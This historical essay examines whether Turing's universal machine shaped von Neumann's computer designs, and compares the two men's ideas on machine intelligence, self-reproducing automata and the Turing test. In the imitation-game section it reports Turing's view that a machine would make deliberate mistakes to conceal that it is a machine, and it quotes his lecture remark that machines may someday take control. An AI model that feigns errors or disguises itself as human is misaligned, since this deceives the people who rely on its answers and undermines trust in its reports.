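All three adders match proposals that Burks recorded in the minutes of a meeting with von Neumann on 23 March 1945. Burks later recalled that von Neumann had cheerfully announced an adder with five tubes, and that Eckert had replied that it would need at least ten. After a few minutes at the blackboard, von Neumann agreed that it needed five tubes for the logic and five for the electronics.

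The argument from the adder fails because these documents show that von Neumann had the design nearly two months before Goldstine wrote his letter. They do not establish when he gave the lectures, because he could have reused an old diagram. The five-cell adder would be a slightly odd choice for a later lecture, since he chose the four-cell version for the First Draft. In the first lecture, however, he expected a computer to multiply two ten-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second, the same figure he gave for the EDVAC in memoranda of August and September 1945, though he could have arrived at it earlier. Overall, the earlier date is somewhat more likely.

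### Knowledge and use

Haigh and Priestley accept that von Neumann almost certainly knew Turing's paper before he began the First Draft. They disagree with Copeland and Fan about whether he used it, so an earlier date would not settle the dispute.

Copeland and Fan argue that the universal machine gave von Neumann his solution to logical control. The universal machine has a fixed mechanism that can obey any instructions on its tape, and Pitts's cells offered a way to build such a mechanism from vacuum tubes. In the First Draft, von Neumann separated the instructions for a particular problem from the general control that carries them out, "no matter what they are". Copeland and Fan grant that in the lecture he never stated the link between the universal machine and the cells. The relay computers also had a fixed mechanism that obeyed changeable instructions, so the similarity does not show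 where von Neumann got the idea.

The lecture is better evidence of how von Neumann thought about the problem. He had discussed Aiken's computer in the earlier lectures, but when he came to the logic of building a computer, he turned to Turing and Pitts. Turing's paper therefore probably helped him think about control in general terms, even if he took no particular component from it.

Haigh and Priestley stress that von Neumann could explain the universal machine clearly, yet did not mention it in the First Draft, in his other detailed design papers of 1945 and 1946, or in the letters and speeches in which he argued for building such computers. The omission from the First Draft means little, because he cited only one work there and gave no reference for the relay computers either. The omission from the letters and speeches means more, because a proof that one machine could do the work of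 all others would have helped his case. But the officials he had to persuade may have cared more about speed than about a theorem in logic.

Haigh and Priestley also say they cannot find any important feature of the design that von Neumann could have got only from Turing. This would be a good test of whether he needed Turing's paper, but it is too strict a test of influence, since people often take an idea from one source when they could have found it in another.

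### The 1946 Princeton report

*Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (June 1946), describes the computer that von Neumann was planning at the Institute for Advanced Study. They began with two kinds of memory, one for numbers and one for instructions. They then observed, without needing any theorem of Turing's, that a single memory could hold both if the instructions were in a numerical code and the machine could distinguish them from numbers.

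On the choice of a code, Burks and colleagues wrote that "formal-logical methods" easily show that some codes are adequate "in abstracto" to make a machine carry out any sequence of its operations that a planner can conceive. They added that the decisive considerations were practical: simple equipment, clarity in applying the code to important problems, and speed.

Burks later explained that the remark about logic referred to the work of Gödel and Turing, including the universal machine. Goldstine also credited Turing with making it clear that formal logic posed no obstacle to devising such codes. The remark is therefore evidence that the designers had Turing's proof in mind. They could conclude from the proof that a suitable code existed, but it could not help them choose a good one. This helps explain how Burks could link the remark to Turing and still deny that Turing had influenced the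 design.

### Turing's own computer

The evidence that von Neumann influenced Turing is much clearer. In 1945 John Womersley of Britain's National Physical Laboratory recruited Turing to design a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), and showed him von Neumann's First Draft. Turing finished his proposal by the end of the year and recommended reading it together with the First Draft, whose nerve-cell notation he adopted and extended.

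Von Neumann's design sends the work through one central arithmetic part, while Turing's distributes the arithmetic and logic among the memory units. Unlike von Neumann, Turing also specified the hardware in detail, included sample programs and explained how the control would work.

Turing did not mention the universal machine in his finished proposal for the ACE, but Copeland found a few typed pages of a draft in which Turing compared the ACE with the machine in his 1936 paper. He could not use the 1936 arrangement "as it stood" in a practical computer, because the time needed to reach an item on a single long tape grows with the amount stored.

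In *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, Corry correctly stresses that Turing discussed only access time in this passage and did not mention storing instructions as data. But Turing would hardly have explained why the old arrangement needed changing if he had seen no connection between the two machines. In 1947 he called computers like the ACE practical versions of the universal machine. Haigh and Priestley therefore go too far when they call Turing machines irrelevant to the people designing the first electronic computers, because Turing was one of those people, though the draft is not evidence about von Neumann.

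In January 1947 Turing visited von Neumann in Princeton for a week or more, leaving his assistant to give his lectures in London. The two men discussed how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, a problem on which both proved results. Turing reported that he had learned little of technical importance because the Americans had kept the British so well informed over the past year. Both men had already published or circulated their main designs, so the visit cannot explain the similarities between the designs. In September 1949 von Neumann wrote to Turing that the Princeton project was going well but was not yet as far along as Turing's.

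### What counts as inventing the computer

The logician Martin Davis sees the computer as primarily an advance in logic, so he gives Turing the central role. According to Copeland and Sommaruga, the claim that the stored program began with Turing's 1936 paper goes back to a 1977 article by Brian Carpenter and Robert Doran, and Davis has argued for it since 1987. Copeland and Sommaruga think the modern computer rests on two ideas, universality and a program stored in the same form as data, and they find both in Turing's paper. In their view, von Neumann's main original contribution was a practical way of coding instructions.

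Daylight objected in *Turing's Influence on Programming* (2012) that Davis had left out most of the engineers. The German engineer Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer by 1941 and Aiken by 1944, and neither depended on Turing's work. Daylight thinks Turing had more influence on programming after his death than on building computers in the 1940s. Corry points out that the computers of the late 1940s were electronic, large, fast, digital and general-purpose as well as stored-program. He regards Turing's paper as at most one more contribution to an achievement that was mainly engineering.

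These historians can agree about what is in the documents and still disagree about who invented the computer, because the answer depends on what counts as the invention. In 1936 Turing already had the general idea of a machine that can imitate any other from a stored description, so he has the claim if that idea was the invention. The First Draft has a much better claim if the invention was a workable plan for an electronic computer, but historians must then decide how von Neumann, Eckert and Mauchly should share the credit.

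The historian Liesbeth De Mol has linked the popular story about Turing to computer science's "need for heroes". But she, Daylight and Maarten Bullynck also found designers after the war who used Turing's idea. One was the Dutch engineer Willem van der Poel, who cited the universal machine in 1952 when he was looking for the simplest computer that would still be universal. He took this goal from Turing, but such computers used hardly any detail of Turing's construction. Daylight, writing as egdaylight, compares van der Poel's aim with von Neumann's interest in how few states a universal machine needs. If von Neumann also took a goal from Turing rather than a layout, comparing their designs would not reveal it.

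## What the two men wrote about machine intelligence

Von Neumann left the universal machine out of his computer designs, but he built on it openly in his work on automata. In September 1948 he explained it to psychologists and biologists, then used it to show how a machine could reproduce itself. In the same years, Turing used it to argue that an ordinary digital computer, with the right program, might pass for a thinking person.

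### Modelling the brain on the ACE

In November 1946 Turing wrote to W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who wanted to build a machine that adapts as a brain does. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* quotes the letter, in which Turing told Ashby that in working on the ACE he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical computing. Turing (1946) advised Ashby to do his experiments on the ACE "instead of building a special machine".

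Ashby's machine would try variations of behaviour and keep the ones that worked. Turing explained that the ACE could do this without any change to its design, because with suitable instructions in its memory it could model any other machine. But the ACE was still only a plan, and Ashby built his own device, the Homeostat.

Turing spent the academic year 1947–48 on leave in Cambridge and wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery*, which was not published until 1968. According to Numerico in *The New Machine*, the report's "unorganised machines" are networks of standard components connected largely at random. Turing compared them to an infant's cortex, much of which has no definite function until training gives it one.

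Another kind of unorganised machine, the P-type, was a Turing machine with no tape and most of its rules missing. When it reached a situation it had no rule for, it chose an action at random. A "pain" signal from the trainer then cancelled the choice, and a "pleasure" signal made it permanent. Turing thought that intelligence also required "initiative", which he defined only as whatever intelligence needs beyond the discipline of following instructions.

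Numerico concludes that by 1948 Turing believed only a machine with a brain-like structure could be truly intelligent. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his letter to Ashby or with his 1950 paper. In the paper, he allowed only digital computers to take his test and noted that a learning machine would be a program running on a digital computer.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator in another room. The interrogator knows the others only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typed answers which one is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper he had a man play against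 the machine instead of a woman, and people now usually treat the game as a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person.

Typed answers hide the players' looks and voices but allow questions on almost any subject. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

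Turing accepted that a machine might be able to think and still lose the imitation game, because its thinking was so unlike a person's. He called this objection very strong, but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well.

### Why one computer can stand for all

Turing argued that admitting only digital computers was not a serious restriction. He considered "discrete state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel with three positions that clicks forward once a second unless a lever holds it. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of the positions. A table gives the wheel's next position for each present position and lever setting. A computer that holds this table can work out what the wheel will do and give the same signals.

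The same method works for any discrete state machine if the computer has enough memory and speed. So if any such machine could do well in the game, one particular computer with a suitable program could too. Turing could therefore treat machine intelligence as mainly a programming problem.

The argument does not automatically cover the brain, since Turing agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete state machine. He replied that an interrogator who saw only typed answers could not use the difference. His reply supports the game as a test of behaviour, but leaves open whether an imitation of a brain would have everything that matters about a real one.

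### The forecast and the objections

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Pure guessing would give 50 per cent. He also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

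He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for these beliefs, and spent much of the paper answering objections. One came from his own 1936 proof that, for any given machine, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Some people took this as evidence that minds are superior to machines. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human mind free of such limits, and that a person who beat one machine in this way would not have beaten all machines.

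The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that one could be certain of a machine's feelings only by being the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He wrote that in practice we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. His reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but it is weaker against someone who believes that other people think, partly because they have brains like one's own, which a computer does not.

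### The child machine

Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce about a billion digits, the capacity he thought the imitation game required. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that the starting program could be fairly simple.

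Turing proposed that an experimenter teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change its structure and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change likely to correct it.

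Rewards would make the actions just before them more likely to recur, and punishments would make them less likely. But a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little information at a time, so the machine would also need a language for receiving orders. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he said his methods were too unorthodox for this to count as a real success. He also expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine.

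In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that if machines thought better than people, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species, even if they could still switch the machines off. In a lecture from about the same time, he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

### Von Neumann's turn to simpler systems

Von Neumann thought the brain was a bad place to start. In his 1946 letter to Wiener, which Lamm quotes in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, he compared neurology to studying ENIAC with no instrument smaller than two feet and no tool more delicate than a fire hose. He preferred to study viruses because they are far simpler than brains but can still multiply.

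In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the published version of his 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium in California, von Neumann compared the brain with the computers of the day, treating both as collections of switches. He knew that nerve cells are not purely on-or-off devices and that the body also uses chemical signals, but he set these facts aside to simplify the discussion. The table gives his estimates.

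| | Vacuum tubes | Nerve cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one system | About 20,000 in ENIAC | About 10 billion in the central nervous system |
| Maximum rate of operation | About 1 million times a second | About 200 times a second |
| Thickness of the controlling part | About 1 millimetre | About a thousandth of a millimetre |

A vacuum tube took up about a billion times as much space as a nerve cell and used about a billion times as much energy. ENIAC weighed 30 tons but could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers. Von Neumann blamed the materials, because a damaged cell membrane usually repairs itself, whereas metal parts that touch may fuse permanently. Engineers therefore could not safely make the parts much smaller.

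He also found that the two systems deal with errors differently. A nerve that reports pressure sends more pulses a second when the pressure is higher, so losing one pulse in a million hardly matters. In a computer, one wrong digit can ruin the whole number. Organisms keep working and correct their faults gradually, while engineers designed computers to make every fault obvious and then stopped them for repair.

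### Doubts about formal logic

Von Neumann thought that engineers could not build much more complex machines without a new theory. Formal logic deals with whether a result can be reached in a finite number of steps, and hardly ever with how many. The number matters in a real computer, because each step takes time and can fail. A computer might need a trillion steps for one problem, so the chance of failure at each step had to be much less than one in a trillion. The best telephone relays failed about once in a billion operations.

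He also saw a limit to what McCulloch and Pitts had proved about their idealised nerve cells. By his summary of their proof, a network of such cells can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. But nobody could write out everything that people recognise as a triangle, including incomplete, curved and shaded ones, let alone everything they see as similar. Von Neumann suggested that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. If so, a programmer could not give a machine this ability by first writing down the rules. Turing's plan to teach a machine was a possible way round this difficulty, though neither man presented it that way.

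### A machine that reproduces itself

Von Neumann then considered an apparent paradox. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods evolution has produced more complex organisms from simpler ones. Yet a machine that builds another must contain both a description of it and the equipment to carry out that description, so it seems that the parent must be more complex than its offspring.

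Von Neumann found the solution in Turing's universal machine, which can imitate machines larger than itself because the description on its tape supplies the extra complexity. Turing's machines produce only symbols, so von Neumann imagined a machine that produces other machines. This machine sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers.

1. A constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
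2. A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller, C, has A build the machine described and has B copy the description. It then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
4. The designer writes a description of A, B and C together and inserts it into them. The complete machine now builds another A, B and C and gives them a copy of the same description, so the offspring can repeat the process.

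Von Neumann had the description cover only A, B and C, which the designer can complete before writing it. This avoids an infinite regress, in which the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. The machine uses the description in two ways. A follows it as instructions for building the offspring, and B copies it so that the offspring has its own.

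The scheme also removes the reason for thinking that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. The constructor stays the same size whatever it builds, and a more complex product only needs a longer description. If the designer adds a description of another device, F, the machine reproduces itself and also makes an F. A random change to the description of F produces a different device without stopping reproduction, much like a harmless mutation, whereas a change to the description of A, B or C would usually stop the machine from reproducing.

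Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum level of complexity, below which machines can make only simpler machines and above which they can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. He did not calculate this level, and the lecture outlined the argument without giving a detailed design. He compared the description to a gene, but warned that real genes probably carry only general cues. Lamm treats the scheme as an account of how self-reproduction is possible rather than as evidence of how cells do it.

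The floating parts made the scheme very hard to work out in detail. Shannon (1958) explains in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that von Neumann later replaced them with an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A square's next state depends on its present state and those of its four nearest neighbours. A "machine" in this grid is a pattern of active squares that can produce another copy of itself.

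The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested that such a model might beg the question, because the organised parts already contained the information. Von Neumann (1955) replied that the surrounding medium is fixed before anyone chooses what to build. For any object chosen afterwards, he could specify a machine that would produce both the object and copies of itself. The information about the object must therefore be in the machine. This answers Lederberg's point about information, though the designer still has to choose rules for the medium that make construction possible.

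### The brain's own language

*The Computer and the Brain* came from lectures that von Neumann prepared for Yale but could not deliver. In it he drew another lesson from Turing's work, that one computer can imitate another by translating the other's instructions into its own. The imitating computer then appears to use one language while working in a different one. According to Shannon, von Neumann suggested that mathematics might be a secondary language of this kind, built on the brain's unknown primary language.

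Von Neumann argued that the brain's logic must differ in structure from ordinary mathematics, because nerve cells are slow and unreliable. A computer may carry out ten million or more operations in sequence, each depending on the last, while the brain probably does more at once and relies on shorter chains. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain calculates as a computer does, but it gives little idea of what the brain's language is like.

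### How their approaches differed

Turing asked whether a machine's behaviour could pass for thought, and left open how the machine should work inside. He relied on programming and teaching, which he could begin with the computers already available. Von Neumann asked how complex automata must be organised to reproduce themselves and survive the failure of their parts. He thought a new mathematical theory had to come first.

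Numerico sees the two men's ideas converging around 1948, partly because both wanted machines that could tolerate mistakes. But they had different mistakes in mind. Von Neumann's theory was mainly about faulty parts. Turing set aside "errors of functioning", such as an electrical fault, and expected a learning machine to make "errors of conclusion", such as a false belief reached by sensible guessing.

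The two men also used models of nerve cells differently. Turing wanted to train randomly connected networks until they did something useful. Von Neumann took McCulloch and Pitts's model cells as ready-made components and asked what someone could build from them. In the discussion after the Hixon lecture, McCulloch said that he had found the right approach only after seeing Turing's paper, and that he and Pitts had treated the brain as a Turing machine. Their friend recalled instead that neither man knew the paper when they wrote their 1943 article. McCulloch is probably the better witness, because he was speaking only five years after the article appeared. If he was right, Turing's paper helped shape the only work that von Neumann cited in the First Draft.

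Barkley Rosser's story that the two men argued at Princeton about the computer and the brain fits these differences, but their later papers do not confirm it. The only work of Turing's that von Neumann discussed in the Hixon lecture was from 1936, and Turing did not list von Neumann in the bibliography of his 1950 paper.

### McCarthy's verdict and the position now

In 1980 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote to William Aspray, who was comparing Turing and von Neumann in his doctoral thesis. McCarthy judged that Turing's idea of using standard computers had prevailed, though it became dominant only around 1960. He thought the child machine had not succeeded, because nobody had invented a mechanism that could start where a child starts and learn as a child does. The programs that worked, such as the medical program MYCIN, had expert knowledge built in.

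McCarthy thought that von Neumann's theory of automata amounted to a few isolated ideas with little influence. One was a method of building reliable machines from unreliable parts by sending each signal along a bundle of wires. In an example of Shannon's, this required 60,000-fold duplication. McCarthy pointed out that electronic components had become reliable enough to make such measures unnecessary. He was not a neutral judge, since he believed that the key to artificial intelligence was to express common sense in formal logic, which von Neumann distrusted.

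McCarthy's verdict on standard computers still holds, because today's language models are programs that run on digital computers, though often on specialised chips. His verdict on the child machine is out of date. Language models begin with little built-in knowledge, learn from enormous amounts of text, and then improve through further training that often uses rewards. This is much closer to Turing's plan than to MYCIN, although the models learn from far more text than any child reads. McCarthy judged von Neumann too harshly, even on self-reproduction. Lamm credits that work with a lasting effect, although researchers still lack the general theory von Neumann wanted.

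Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a three-player version of his test with five-minute conversations. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they identified it correctly in 27 per cent of games, far below Turing's limit of 70. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instruction, passed for the human 56 per cent of the time. Llama needed thousands of times the storage that Turing had predicted. People now speak of machines thinking, as he expected, but others still contradict them.
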